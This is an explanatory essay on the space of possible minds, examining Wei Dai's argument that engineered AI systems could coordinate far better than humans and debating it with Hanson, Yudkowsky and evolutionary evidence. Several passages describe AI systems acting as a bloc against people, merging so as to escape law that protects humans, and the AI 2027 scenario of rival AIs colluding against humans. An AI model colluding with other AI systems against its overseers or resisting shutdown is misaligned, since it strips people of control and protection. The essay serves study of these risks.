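# The space of possible minds: whether engineering reaches further than biological evolution did, and what that means for coordination

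## What is the argument that artificial minds could coordinate far better than humans?

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. It includes human and animal minds, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people have built or may yet build, and many minds that nobody will ever build. Natural selection produced every mind that existed before computers. Engineers use different methods, which may produce different kinds of mind. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued that they will, and that some of these minds will work together far better than people do. He worried that many separate AI systems might act as a single bloc in dealing with people.

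### Basic terms

In this argument, a mind is any system that takes in information, forms expectations about the world and chooses actions that serve its ends, whether or not it has feelings. An AI system, as defined in the Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Many AI systems, such as spam filters, are hardly minds in this sense. Dai's argument concerns the ones that act to achieve goals.

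Biologists and philosophers often state natural selection as a short list of conditions. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) identifies the core of these lists as variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires DNA. If companies copy AI models, alter the copies and keep the ones that customers pay for, the conditions hold, and the population will change over time even if nobody aims at the result. This is selection among AI systems. Engineering search, by contrast, is the deliberate design and training of AI systems, by people or by other AI systems. When Dai writes of "designers or evolution" exploring new minds, the phrase covers both.

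Natural selection and engineering are both optimising searches, which go through candidates and keep whatever does better by some measure, such as surviving offspring or a training score. Such a search doesn't try every possible design. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, describes gradient descent, the method by which developers train language models. Gradient descent makes only small changes, each of which has to help right away, so it can get stuck where a large redesign would have worked better. Evolution has the same limitation. A search's reachable region is the part of mind design space it could arrive at, given its starting point, materials and time.

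Coordination ability means how well agents with partly different aims reach and keep arrangements that leave them better off than acting separately. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) describes problems of cooperation as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. The *Coordination / Cooperation* entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, gives driving on the same side of the road as an easy case and moving everybody to a better social media platform as a hard one. It uses "cooperation" for cases where each party is also tempted to gain at the others' expense. Dai's argument covers all of these cases.

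Agreement is not enough for coordination. Ten fishing crews may all believe that the fish stock is collapsing and that everyone should catch less, but each may keep fishing because none trusts the others to stop. Coordination also doesn't require kindness, since the members of a price-fixing cartel can coordinate very well while caring nothing for their customers or one another.

The last term is the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is). Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined an AI whose utility is 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same rule for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war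 or take half the universe each. Suppose a war would give each a 30% chance of winning, with a 40% chance of ruin for both. Each then values the war at 0.3 and a fair coin toss for the whole universe at 0.5, so even these two could gain from a deal. But whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to break the deal, and much of what people call coordination consists of finding ways around this problem.

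### The exchange between Dai and Hanson

Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, starts from the view that AI systems will probably coordinate with each other more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can. Dai's main example is merging, in which two or more AI systems replace themselves with one successor that pursues a compromise between their aims. Most of the post is about the consequences, and it argues against a 2009 essay by the economist Robin Hanson.

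Hanson (2009) argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that sharing a law with future robots matters more than giving them the right values. He was responding to a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that the right values were essential. If you had to move to another country, he writes, you would look for one where you could prosper without fearing for your life or property, and would hardly choose by the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. While robots are roughly as capable as people, both sides mainly need to accept some law for settling disputes. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in, with few skills to sell and a strong interest in neighbours who respect property rights. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

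The argument depends mostly on this condition. Retirees are safe in a foreign country largely because the locals need courts and property rights for their own dealings, and taking protection away from one group would put everyone else's at risk. Dai replied that AI systems that could merge, or do something like it, would not need law to keep peace among themselves, let alone the law that protects people. Trying to carry today's legal institutions into the age of AI, as Hanson recommended, would then "likely be futile". Dai also doubted that comfortable retirement was much of a goal, since most of what the future could hold would be lost even if many humans survived that way.

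A commenter on Hanson's essay had raised a similar worry, arguing that fair markets of the kind Hanson described arise only where no elite has the power to cheat. That condition might hold if robots are numerous and compete with one another, but very good coordination among them would remove the safeguard. *AI 2027* gives a fictional example, in which an American and a Chinese AI with different goals agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

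Dai's inference leaves room for exceptions. AI systems that no longer needed law among themselves might still respect human property because trade with people was profitable, or because their makers had built them to. And AI systems that coordinated only somewhat better than people would presumably still have disputes that they could settle with smaller losses in court than by force. Hanson's picture therefore depends a good deal on how much better AI systems coordinate, though this matters less for the wider question of whether AI could take power from people. Jonathan Paulson questioned the whole assumption that AIs would coordinate well in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023). Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that the conquistadors had colonised much of the Americas while fighting each other. On that view, superior coordination would make a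 bad outcome worse or more likely, but people could lose control without it.

Hanson commented on Dai's post that it seemed "implausible on its face" that AI is vastly better at coordination, and that he would remain sceptical until he heard good arguments. Dai asked what was wrong with the proposed mechanism. He also cited Hanson's earlier statement that many factors influence coordination and that even agents with perfectly matching values may coordinate badly. This puzzled Dai, who thought that most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values.

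Hanson's remark brings to mind failures that happen even when people want the same thing, as when two rescue teams search the same valley twice because they can't talk to each other. Dai's examples, given elsewhere in the same discussion, came from large companies, where staff shirk, managers build empires, and the business pays for monitoring and red tape to limit both. Employees who cared only about the company's success would do much less shirking and empire-building. The two diagnoses lead to different forecasts. If conflicting values are the main obstacle, AI systems that could combine or align their values would avoid most of the problem. If other factors matter more, even identical copies of one AI might coordinate poorly. Paulson took roughly this position in 2023, doubting that it is trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself.

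Dai then offered a second argument instead of pressing the point about values. This argument works by "abstracting away from the specific mechanism", so it doesn't depend on AI systems merging or having explicit utility functions. Several readers of the post had attacked the assumption of explicit utility functions, with good reason. The aims of a neural network, so far as it has any, are spread across a very large number of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read them off and average them with another network's. The general argument avoids that difficulty, but it doesn't explain how a better coordinator would work.

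### The four premises

Dai's general argument takes up only a few sentences. Laid out step by step, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Wider search: engineering search or selection among AI systems will explore a much larger region of mind design space than biological evolution did.
2. Better coordinators exist: that larger region contains minds much better at coordination than humans.
3. Selection for coordination: coordination ability gives a competitive advantage, so designers or selection will favour it.
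4. No cancelling trade-off: no conflict with other valued qualities will hold the winning designs near human levels of coordination.

Conclusion: the designs that win out will coordinate much better than humans do.

Dai is more confident about some of these steps than about others. Dai says that better coordinators are "bound to be" in the larger region and that "we should certainly expect" designers or evolution to optimise for coordination, but gives no date for the wider search, saying only that it will come "sooner or later". Dai also concedes that the argument "doesn't guarantee" its conclusion, because designers or selection might have to give up coordination ability for something else they value. But Dai thinks that nobody should expect such a trade-off "by default", without a specific reason, and that it becomes less likely as the search covers more ground. This puts the burden of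 proof on the sceptic, which is open to dispute.

Evidence about both evolution and engineering bears on whether the search will be wider. Biologists can say something about which minds natural selection could have produced, given its starting materials and its tendency to build on what already exists. For engineering, there are records of what developers have tried and how much the results differ from human minds and from each other. Dai wrote that designers or evolution will "be able to" explore the larger region, but an ability that nobody uses would not support the conclusion. So the designs that developers actually pay to build count for more than those they could build in principle. For selection among AI systems, the relevant evidence is how varied the competing systems are, since selection can only choose among variants that exist.

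Engineering could reach more kinds of minds than evolution did without reaching any that coordinate better than people. This would happen if people already coordinated about as well as any mind could. Game theorists can help by proving what agents with unusual abilities, such as reading each other's programs, could achieve in situations where people get stuck. Experiments in which AI agents negotiate or share resources can also provide evidence, provided that people face the same tasks for comparison. Proof that some obstacle to coordination defeats every possible mind would be evidence against the argument, and disputes over how to divide the gains from a deal may be such an obstacle.

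Dai's support for the competitive advantage comes largely from the economics of the firm. In a company of people, the costs of coordination grow faster than the company does, which eventually limits its size. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) would change this, and a company that could keep growing would have an obvious edge. The history of firms, cooperation in nature, and what buyers and developers of AI reward are also relevant. The advantage also has to reach the design that coordinates well. If others can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing their share, a group may prosper while its most cooperative members lose out.

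Searching through more designs can overcome some trade-offs between coordination and other qualities, but not all. Suppose that one in a thousand randomly chosen designs combines excellent coordination with everything else buyers want. Trying ten designs then gives about a 1% chance of finding one, and trying ten thousand makes it almost certain. This is the pattern behind Dai's claim that trade-offs matter less as the search widens. But if excellent coordination rules out one of the other qualities altogether, no number of designs will help. Engineers could look for such conflicts by measuring whether changes that make AI agents better at coordinating with each other make them worse at something their owners or governments insist on. Dai's post includes a possible case, in which an AI that people can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one that they can't.

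## What does it mean to speak of a space of possible minds?

Dai's premise of a wider search compares the sizes of two regions, which assumes that minds form a space in which regions have sizes. A space here is a collection of things with some way of telling which are close to each other. Paint makers arrange colours this way, by hue and brightness. Nobody has settled which properties to use for minds, and writers have meant different things by "the space of possible minds".

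### From Sloman's paper to Shanahan's diagram

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman introduced the idea in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) reports that Sloman expected the space to have many discontinuities, rather than being a smooth continuum or a simple division between things with minds and things without. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the results by studying the underlying mechanisms.

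More than twenty years later, Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, paired the space of designs with a space of requirements, the jobs and surroundings a design has to cope with. A comparison of two designs should list their strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, as a good consumer report does, and need not give a score. One of Sloman's examples is an alarm mechanism, a fast and crude part of a mind that watches for danger and can interrupt everything else. It may save an animal from a predator, but it also goes off at harmless noises, so its value depends on how dangerous the surroundings are.

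Another of Sloman's examples bears on coordination. Catriona Kennedy built a program for protecting software in which several monitors watch the system and one another. Each monitor can restore the original code of any other that misbehaves, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once. Sloman did not claim that this design occurs in nature, but he remarked that a group of people might manage a similar pact if they had telepathy.

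Most people who discuss the risks of AI know the idea from *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It maps possible minds as nested regions. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much from one another. The regions around the dot add, in turn, minds that are smarter than humans but still people in some sense, whatever those minds might grow into, and all other minds. These regions are part of a larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection, since it designs complex things without being a mind. LessWrong's entry on mind design space lists what you can assume about a complete stranger because they are human, such as that they speak a language and have felt anger. You can't assume the same of a random alien or AI.

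Yudkowsky mainly objected to asking what "AIs" will do, as though they were one kind of thing. He wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. His evidence was ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria because so many other genes have come to depend on it. In the comments under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but rejected this evidence. He replied that ATP synthase is a building block, like the word "the" in English. Every English document contains that word, but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. The petunia comparison also depends on which traits are compared. A person and a petunia have similar chemistry, but two chatbots are much more alike in their ability to answer a letter. Yudkowsky gave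 no measure of similarity, so his remark is more useful as a warning about the word "AI" than as a finding about how much AI designs differ.

Yampolskiy tried to make the space precise. He argued that if a brain can be accurately simulated, then minds are programs. A program is a string of zeros and ones, and every such string represents a whole number, so one could in principle put all minds into a numbered list, which makes the set countable. The set is also infinite, because one can take a mind whose favourite number is 7 and copy it with the favourite number 8, then 9, and so on. One can also make it wait one nanosecond after each step of its computation, then two, then three. These proofs count minds as distinct even when they differ very slightly. By the same standard, you would become a new mind on learning a phone number, and Yampolskiy accepts that one can see learning this way.

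Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, brought the phrase to a wider audience. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credited it to Sloman and took it to include the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, forms of intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. He wanted to find the structure of this space "in some kind of principled way". Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, drew the space with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and put today's chatbots further from humans than the bee or the octopus are. A completely inscrutable entity would go next to a brick, because nobody could apply the concept of consciousness to it, but Shanahan notes that the two might be far apart on a third axis for complexity. He calls the diagram philosophically problematic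 and says its purpose is purely rhetorical. Other researchers have since proposed more systematic maps. For example, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, place cells, brains and AI systems along shared dimensions.

### Four sets that people run together

Arguments about possible minds often switch between four sets, each smaller than the one before. The largest contains every mind that can be described without contradiction. It includes AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. Hutter defined AIXI exactly, but no computer can run it, so it is missing even from Yampolskiy's infinite list, which contains only programs.

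Buildable minds are the ones that physics allows. A mind that kept acquiring larger favourite numbers would eventually run out of matter to store them in, but the space of buildable minds is still very large. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Michael Levin (2022) discusses living structures that are physically realisable and "not merely logically possible", and thinks that life on Earth is a tiny sample of them. Researchers have already made some odd ones, including tadpoles that can learn visual tasks with eyes on their tails and a dish of neurons trained to fly a flight simulator.

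The third set contains the designs a search can reach. Whether a design belongs to it depends much less on the size of the surrounding space than on whether workable steps lead to the design. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, gives the example of the proteins in the eye. The protein that detects green light is very unlikely to assemble from scratch, but it is about 96% the same as the one that detects red, so a few changes to an existing protein are enough to produce it. Engineers also start from existing material, usually human data and earlier AI systems. The closest they could come to drawing a mind at random would be to set up a large neural network and never train it, and such a network outputs noise.

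The smallest set contains minds that would survive competition with the other reachable minds. Yampolskiy's slow minds would be easy to make, since a developer only has to add a pause after every step. But a faster copy would beat them at almost anything, and nobody would buy them.

A conclusion about one set of minds may not hold for another. If no describable mind can do something, then no buildable, reachable or surviving mind can do it either. A mind that somebody has built is both buildable and describable, but a description of a superb coordinator does not show that anyone could build it, or that a company training AI models would ever come across it. Dai's premise that better coordinators exist concerns reachable minds, and the claims about competition and trade-offs concern surviving ones. Most of the famous statements about how enormous mind space is concern describable minds.

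### Width and the orthogonality thesis

People also confuse the claim that the space of minds is wide with the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no restriction on which final goals it can have. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means roughly skill at getting what one wants. On this view, a highly intelligent mind could care only about paperclips.

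The space of possible minds could be large whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true. Suppose that every sufficiently intelligent mind came to want the same things. The thesis would be false, but minds could still differ enormously in speed, memory, senses and the number of bodies they control. Or suppose that only brains built like ours could think, but that a surgeon could make such a brain want anything. The thesis would then be true, even though the space was very small.

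Dai's argument depends much more on a wide space of possible minds than on the thesis. If all highly intelligent minds ended up with the same goals, they might coordinate more easily, unless each wanted the same thing for itself. Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers have to bargain because two very capable minds can want very different things.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and rejects the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about organisms. But Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the way evolution produced intelligence can't settle that. It may bear on which combinations a search is likely to find. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality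 theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the modest claim of possibility and then assume a much stronger one, such as that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. Defenders of the stronger claim need evidence about how AI systems come to have their goals.

### The trillion-bit argument

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) or fewer. There are 2^(10^12) strings of a trillion bits, a number with about 300 billion digits. The claim that every mind fears death has that many chances to be false, and the claim that at least one mind does not fear death has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that one should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do it. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no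 design choices, since the reasoning does not depend on the exact number.

Many trillion-bit strings encode the same mind, so they are not all separate "chances". Suppose that some mind's program needs a billion bits, and that the computer stops reading when the program ends. The remaining 999 billion bits of a trillion-bit string can then be anything, so the same mind appears in 2^(10^12 − 10^9) different strings. Yampolskiy's favourite numbers and time delays similarly turn one mind into infinitely many without adding much variety.

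So a count needs a measure, a rule for how much each mind contributes to the total, and different rules can give very different answers. Suppose a tiny computer reads strings of five bits, and only three programs on it produce a mind. The program 01 makes a mind that accepts every deal, and the computer ignores the three bits that follow. The programs 11010 and 11011 make minds that refuse every deal and differ only in their favourite number. The share of these possible minds that refuses deals depends on the rule we use to count them.

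If you count programs, two of the three minds refuse. If you instead weight programs by simplicity, giving a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), the accepting mind has a weight of 1/4 and each refusing mind 1/32, so the refusers have 20% of the total. Counting strings also gives 20%, because padding gives shorter programs more strings, and the accepting program fills eight of the ten strings that produce a mind. If you count ways of behaving, there are two, accepting and refusing, so refusal makes up half.

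Each rule has problems. Counting programs gives most of the weight to the longest ones. More than half of all strings of up to a trillion bits have the full length, and all but about one in a million are within 20 bits of it. Without an upper limit on length, the rule fails, because if infinitely many minds each had the same chance of being picked, the chances would add up to zero or infinity rather than one. "A randomly chosen mind" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how to choose.

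Simplicity weighting avoids this difficulty, because the weights add up to at most one as long as no program is the beginning of another. It can also overturn results that rest on equal weights. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Gyges points out that Hutter and his colleagues proved that this no longer holds when simpler problems get more weight. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If translating from one language to another takes an extra thousand bits, a mind's weight may change by a factor of up to 2^1000. There is also no particular reason to think developers find designs in proportion to their simplicity.

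Measuring differences in behaviour comes closest to what Dai's argument needs. One could put each mind through a set of bargaining and sharing games, record its choices, and treat two minds as far apart when their records differ a lot. The minds that differ only in their favourite number would then occupy the same point. The choice of tests still matters, just as imagining another axis moved Shanahan's inscrutable entity away from the brick. If most of the tests were chess problems, the chess programs would spread out and the negotiators would crowd together.

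Even a good map of how minds differ would not show how probable each kind is. Alaska has about a sixth of the land in the United States but far less than a sixth of the people. *Artificial Fun* (2016), a paper that relates possible minds to the kinds of fun they could have, makes a similar inference about minds from the size of the space. It argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than humans because the space is vast and human minds can carry out only a limited number of algorithms. These premises support at most the conclusion that most possible minds are not human, and those minds could be less intelligent than humans.

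Yudkowsky made a more careful version of the inference later in 2008, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He described a man who put his odds of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, since he would either win or not, when he should have spread his belief evenly over all the combinations of balls. Yudkowsky argued in the same way that aliens probably won't have a sense of humour, because minds with humour fill only a thin slice of the possibilities. But spreading belief evenly makes sense for a lottery because the machine is built to give every combination the same chance, and minds don't arise that way. One commenter answered that useful traits will recur, and that humour may be one of them. Another objected that drawing a space with humour on one axis doesn't show which minds can be made to work.

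The same post also shows how much the argument depends on the choice of scale. Yudkowsky expected that an AI running on ordinary processors and rapidly improving itself from below human level to far above it would need either fewer than 10^15 computing steps in a row, which take less than a week, or more than 10^19, which take over a century. He thought the range in between was not a wide target. The middle range is the narrower one if every tenfold increase counts the same, since it covers four of them and the range below it covers fifteen, but it is 9,999 times as wide as the range below it if every step counts the same. Yudkowsky described this as a fairly naive version of the argument.

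Gyges considers this style of reasoning a mistake and compares it with the creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Both arguments treat a structured search of a huge space as though it were a random draw. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already made this objection about gradient descent, and Pope has argued that realistic designs fill only a thin part of the space. The criticism applies more to the post about lotteries than to the essay about the trillion bits, which was only a warning against generalising. Gyges concedes that the talk of size may have been meant only to show what is possible in principle. The criticism also doesn't imply that the minds engineers can reach are similar to ours, and Gyges grants that an AI could easily be as different from people as crabs are.

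### What size alone can support

The space of possible minds is so large that we have good reason to distrust sweeping claims about it, including some that Dai's critics might make. One working counterexample would refute such a claim, and there are many minds that might provide one. For example, someone might claim that no mind could bind itself to a promise without a court to enforce it, because people find this so hard. Yudkowsky thinks that such claims usually come from imagining oneself in the other mind's place and reporting what one would do there.

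But no number of possible minds makes a logical impossibility possible, and Yudkowsky spoke only of logically consistent properties. Two minds can't each own the whole universe, so Dai's two maximisers will always have something to divide. Counting also gives limits that hold for every mind in the trillion-bit set. There are vastly more lists of two trillion coin tosses than there are minds in the set, so for nearly every list, no mind in the set starts out with it memorised.

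The caution also applies to optimistic claims about AI coordination. "AIs will coordinate with each other" generalises over an enormous range of possible systems, and their variety might make coordination harder. Yampolskiy observes that two minds may struggle to communicate if they share no protocol, culture or environment. Two AI systems from distant parts of the space could have less in common with each other than either has with its human users. Dai's argument requires good coordinators to win out. It doesn't require every AI to be one, but the good coordinators would still need partners they can understand.

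We can't infer from the size of the space how probable any particular kind of mind is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes up a similar problem about goals. Some philosophers say that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, and "most" needs a measure here too. The paper concludes from general considerations only that, if there is such a tendency, people shouldn't be extremely confident before they deploy a capable system that it won't seek power. This conclusion doesn't establish how likely power-seeking is.

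Similarly, Dai states that a much larger region is "bound to" contain better coordinators, but whether a larger region makes them more likely depends on what the extra designs add. A developer who trains one model a million times, each from a different random starting point, has explored a million programs but may have found only one kind of negotiator.

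## Which minds could biological evolution reach, and which could it not?

Natural selection has had about four billion years and a great many organisms to work with. *Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) cites an estimate of about five hundred million extinct animal species, compared with a few million living ones. Dai's premise of a wider search is a comparison with this record, so it depends on how far the biological search got and what limited it.

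### Why natural selection searches locally

Offspring differ only slightly from their parents, and a variant that dies before breeding passes nothing on. Natural selection can therefore reach a design only through a chain of organisms that each survived to reproduce. The French geneticist François Jacob illustrated this with the lung. In his account, it began in freshwater fish in stagnant pools with little oxygen. These fish swallowed air and absorbed some of the oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a slightly larger surface there did slightly better, so over many generations the surface grew and bulged into pouches, which became lungs.

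Evolution is much less likely to reach an ability if the intermediate steps don't help. Suppose that a new ability needs two particular mutations, that each occurs in one birth in 100 million, and that a population has a million births per generation. Each mutation then appears about once in 100 generations. If the first is useful enough to spread through the population, the second will appear alongside it after roughly another 100 generations. But if neither helps without the other, and each dies out whenever it appears alone, both have to occur in the same birth, which happens about once in ten billion generations. Real populations do somewhat better, because a useless but harmless mutation can persist long enough for the second to appear. But an ability that needed ten mutations, none of which helped without the others, would still be far out of reach, however useful it was.

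Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer who has a plan and orders materials for the job. Wings are modified legs, and part of the mammalian ear is a modified piece of jaw. New proteins often begin when a gene is accidentally duplicated, and one copy keeps doing the old job while the other is free to change. Most new genes seem to come from old ones. Biologists have also found genes that arose from DNA that previously coded for nothing, though Jacob had thought the chance of a working protein arising from scratch was practically zero.

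Evolution works by modifying inherited designs, which leaves some odd results. An octopus eye works almost exactly like ours, but its light-sensitive cells point towards the light and ours point away from it. Our nerve fibres therefore run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which gives each eye a blind spot. An engineer could turn the retina round, but no vertebrate lineage has done so, presumably because the half-turned versions would see worse. Jacob thought the human brain was another case, with a reasoning part added on top of an old emotional part like a jet engine on a horse cart. Neuroscientists have since abandoned this layered picture because other vertebrates have counterparts of the same regions, but the brain did evolve through changes to an inherited design.

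A part also becomes harder to change as other parts come to depend on it. ATP synthase, Yudkowsky's example, makes the molecule that cells use to carry energy, so a mutation that breaks it usually kills the cell. Mahendrarajah, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life*, compared 800 genomes and concluded that its two main types separated more than four billion years ago. The basic architecture has lasted ever since. But a part stays fixed only while the organism's way of life depends on it. Of 33 members of one group of bacteria, many with very small genomes, ten had lost genes needed to build ATP synthase. Four of the 50 major bacterial groups had only the type that is usual in archaea, a different branch of single-celled life.

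The neuron is the best candidate for a part of the mind that evolution could not easily replace. Nearly every animal with a nervous system relies on the same kinds of electrical impulse and chemical signal, and a lineage could replace them only if the animals at every intermediate stage could still survive and move.

### What an evolved mind has to work with

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections between them. The genome is too small to list these connections even at one bit each, so it has to encode rules for growing a brain that then learns. Copying errors are a bigger barrier to encoding more than genome length is. Every child has several dozen new mutations, and selection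 can remove harmful ones only at a limited rate, which limits how much DNA can carry instructions that matter. Genomes can be much longer than ours, and some lungfish have more than ten times as much DNA as people do.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and that energy has to come from food. An animal whose brain needed 20 kilowatts, less than a single rack of AI servers can draw, would have to eat as much as 150 people.

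Nerve signals are slow. The fastest travel at about 120 metres per second, and many thin fibres carry them at less than 2. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second. A message crossing a brain one kilometre wide would take more than eight seconds by the fastest nerve and about five millionths of a second by optical fibre. Large evolved minds therefore have to be compact. Human brains also have to start small, because a baby's head must pass through its mother's pelvis. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Some researchers think the limit is the mother's energy supply rather than her pelvis, but in either case most of the growth happens after birth, while adults feed and protect the child.

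Two more limits on evolved minds affect coordination. An evolved mind generally has one body, with insect colonies as a partial exception, and it can't copy what it learns directly into another. A skilled negotiator can teach others but can't produce a second negotiator with the same memories and judgment. People also can't read each other's minds, so they have to infer intentions from words, faces and past behaviour, all of which can mislead. The fishing crews who don't trust one another to stop fishing would find it much easier to cooperate if each could inspect the others' plans.

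### How varied evolved minds still are

Within these limits natural selection has produced some very different minds. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and each arm has its own neural cluster that controls it with considerable independence. New Caledonian crows choose tools they will need later. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, but a forager that has found flowers can dance on the comb to show other bees how far away the flowers are and in which direction.

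The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. It is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes, and it can find short routes between pieces of food in a maze. Solé and colleagues describe this with a formula for the effort of moving fluid through each tube, LQ²/2D, where L is the tube's length, Q the flow through it and D how easily fluid passes. If two equally wide tubes connect two pieces of food and one is twice as long as the other, the total effort is lowest when two thirds of the flow goes through the short tube. Heavy flow makes a tube wider, which draws in more flow, so the mould ends up relying on the short route. The cell does this without representing the problem or calculating an answer, and the result depends partly on the maze that the experimenter built.

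Slime moulds can also fuse with one another and pass on a learned habit without teaching it, which no animal with a brain can do. David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour, whose work Solé and colleagues cite, trained slime moulds to tolerate a harmless substance that they normally avoid, then let them fuse with untrained ones. The untrained moulds acquired the tolerance if the fusion lasted long enough. This is far more limited than the merging of Dai's AI systems, because the moulds shared only one simple habit, and the memory may be nothing more than chemicals that the cell had absorbed.

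### Does convergence mean that good designs are few?

Separate lineages often evolve similar solutions, which biologists call convergence. If minds converge too, there may be few good designs, and a wider search might find little that evolution missed.

Evolution has sometimes reached similar designs independently. Camera eyes arose separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in jellyfish. The brains of birds and mammals have evolved apart for some 340 million years and have very different structures, yet both groups learn by association and make decisions in similar ways. The networks of genes that control a cell also behave much like neurons, which respond once their combined input passes a threshold, although the molecules are different. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) attributes such cases to shared pressures or to deeper mathematical constraints.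 It contrasts this with the views of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that evolution would produce a completely different living world if it started again, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who expected AI to yield "artificial aliens" that think in ways we can't. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* similarly suggests that there may be only a limited number of ways to configure a nervous system for flexible behaviour.

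Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lineages were never fully independent. Birds and mammals both inherited neurons and a basic brain plan from their common ancestor. The octopus is a better test, since its last common ancestor with us was probably a small worm-like animal, but that animal almost certainly had neurons already. *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis, 2012), a review of George McGhee's book on convergence, attributes convergence to a finite number of ecological niches, each exploited by many organisms with a common origin. On that account, convergence depends as much on the Earth and on ancestry as on which designs are possible. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machines. Two systems may resemble each other for the fairly trivial reason that they share training data or architecture, or because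 there are few ways to solve the kind of problem they both face.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that researchers have established much convergence between animal minds. Researchers usually look for human abilities, such as planning, and then find them in crows or apes. They have called crows "feathered apes" but do not judge apes by the abilities of crows. The findings about crows are also disputed. Experiments haven't settled whether a crow that picks up a tool it will need later has any idea of the future.

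Barton and Barrett also argue that researchers can't separate thinking from the senses and the body, which differ enormously between species. For example, the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes is about twice as large in humans as in macaques, while visual areas further along are about seven times as large. These later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is hard to say where seeing stops and thinking begins. That makes it hard to say that two animals with different eyes and limbs have evolved "the same" way of thinking.

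The case for convergence is strongest where physics limits which designs can work. Jacob counts at least three optical principles behind the image-forming eyes that animals have evolved, and there may not be many more. Physics constrains minds less, and the animals whose minds seem to have converged also shared handicaps. None could copy what it had learned into another body or inspect a partner's brain. If crows, apes and octopuses all turned out to have the same difficulties cooperating with strangers, that would show how hard the problem is for animals with those handicaps, but it would be much weaker evidence about minds without them.

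### Three maps of cognition

Solé and colleagues tried to show which kinds of mind exist and which are missing by placing known systems on three maps. One covers life without neurons, plus comparison cases such as organs and a simple worm. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development (how a body grows and takes shape). Another places animals and machines by agency, computational complexity and how much the agents interact. The third covers pairs of a human and an AI. In the text, its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the degree of human control and the depth of exchange between the two, but the diagram's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of human control.

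On all three maps, the known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to accidents of evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of current design. They say that they placed systems relative to one another and that the space "is not metric". The widths of the gaps therefore can't be measured, and the maps can't show whether engineers have covered a larger region than evolution has.

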